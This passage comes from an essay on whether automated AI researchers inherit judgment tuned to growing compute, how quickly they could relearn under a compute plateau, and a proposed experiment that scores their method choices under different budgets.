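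The tests were also far below the scale at which many of the habits matter. Jaffe and Sherburn published one sample task, which is not part of the benchmark, in which the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens for a model with 33.5 million parameters. Each training run takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a five-billionth of the largest runs today. A single run lasting all 40 hours would use at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that scale, a Researcher with excellent taste could reasonably ignore the correction to the Kaplan rule, one of the most valuable discoveries about large models.

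Open-ended judgment still seems harder for models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's tests of AI systems. One of the new tasks asked models to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

### Whether automated researchers could relearn quickly

Outdated habits might not last long in a system that can run hundreds of experiments in a few days. Only about 3 percent of the changes that Karpathy's agent tried were improvements, so it succeeded more by running many quick experiments than by guessing well. Such a system can measure a 3 percent gain and keep it without first judging whether a gain of that size is worth having. It also has no career invested in the old methods. Skilled people had overlooked both the ignored setting and the missing regularisation for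 months.

Automated researchers may also come to need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same run. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between predicting a repeat of the last score and the limit set by random variation. When compute plateaus, a model that predicts results well could skip experiments with obvious outcomes and use its chips for the uncertain ones.

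But small experiments can't correct every habit. METR notes that the value of a new pretraining method may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars training a large model. Suppose a final training run uses a tenth of a laboratory's yearly compute for research and development, the ratio Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI. The laboratory could then run ten experiments of that size a year if it did nothing else, or 10,000 at a thousandth of the size. An automated researcher would get plenty of feedback on small models but almost none on which small results hold in large ones.

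Forethought thinks researchers need less taste to recognise a scale-dependent improvement in a larger run, so growing compute has also made good judgment less necessary. If compute stopped growing, they would have to find the remaining improvements from smaller differences and noisier evidence.

How much this matters depends on the kind of plateau. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, the compute used by one of today's largest runs would be enough for 500 experiments at the full permitted size, so an automated researcher could relearn what works by testing ideas directly at that size. If the total stock of chips is fixed and companies keep training the largest models they can, full-size results would stay rare. They would still accumulate at one scale, so judgment about that scale should slowly improve.

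### A test that changes the budget

Researchers could test this by training automated researchers on results from one compute budget and scoring their choices under another. They would need perhaps 30 methods whose value changes with scale in different ways, such as optimizers, mixtures of experts, data filters and hand-designed components. Some should be unpublished, so that models can't recall how they turned out. Training each method at five budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP, with ten combinations of settings at each, would take about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly 9,300 H100 hours at full speed, or $23,000 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. Real training runs below full speed, so the actual cost might be several times higher.

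Copies of the same model would then train on research histories that use half of the methods. In one group's histories, the compute budget rises tenfold each round, and the reward depends on how well the chosen method works in the next round. In the other group's histories, the budget stays fixed. Both groups would choose among the remaining methods, once with a rising budget and once with a fixed one. Each choice would be scored by how much extra compute the chosen method needs to match the best one at the budget used for judging.

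If taste depends on growth, the first group should do better under rising budgets and worse under fixed ones. Its mistakes should also reflect the habits, such as picking methods with crossover points it will never reach and turning down small gains that were available immediately. A third group, trained at a low fixed budget and scored at a high one, would distinguish unfamiliarity with a scale from unfamiliarity with a plateau. If all three groups made equally good choices, there would be much less reason to worry about inherited judgment.

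The same set-up could measure relearning if researchers gave each group a limited number of new trials at the fixed budget and recorded how much compute the first group used before it caught up with the second. Allowing thousands of small trials but only ten at full size would imitate the conditions of a large laboratory.

People can't erase their experience, but a simpler version of the test would work for them. Half of a group of experts would learn that their budget will grow tenfold next year, and half that it will stay the same. If experts take the future budget into account, the two groups should choose different experiments. TasteVal could add this condition for both people and models by changing a few sentences in the instructions and scoring the chosen methods at the promised budget.

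Even the largest runs in this test would use only a five-millionth of the compute of today's largest runs. A company could run the test at a more realistic scale with its own records. It could show a model everything the company knew on a certain date, ask which methods to adopt, and compare the answers with later training runs. But those records cover only the methods the company chose to scale up, so it would have to pay for some large runs of methods it had rejected.
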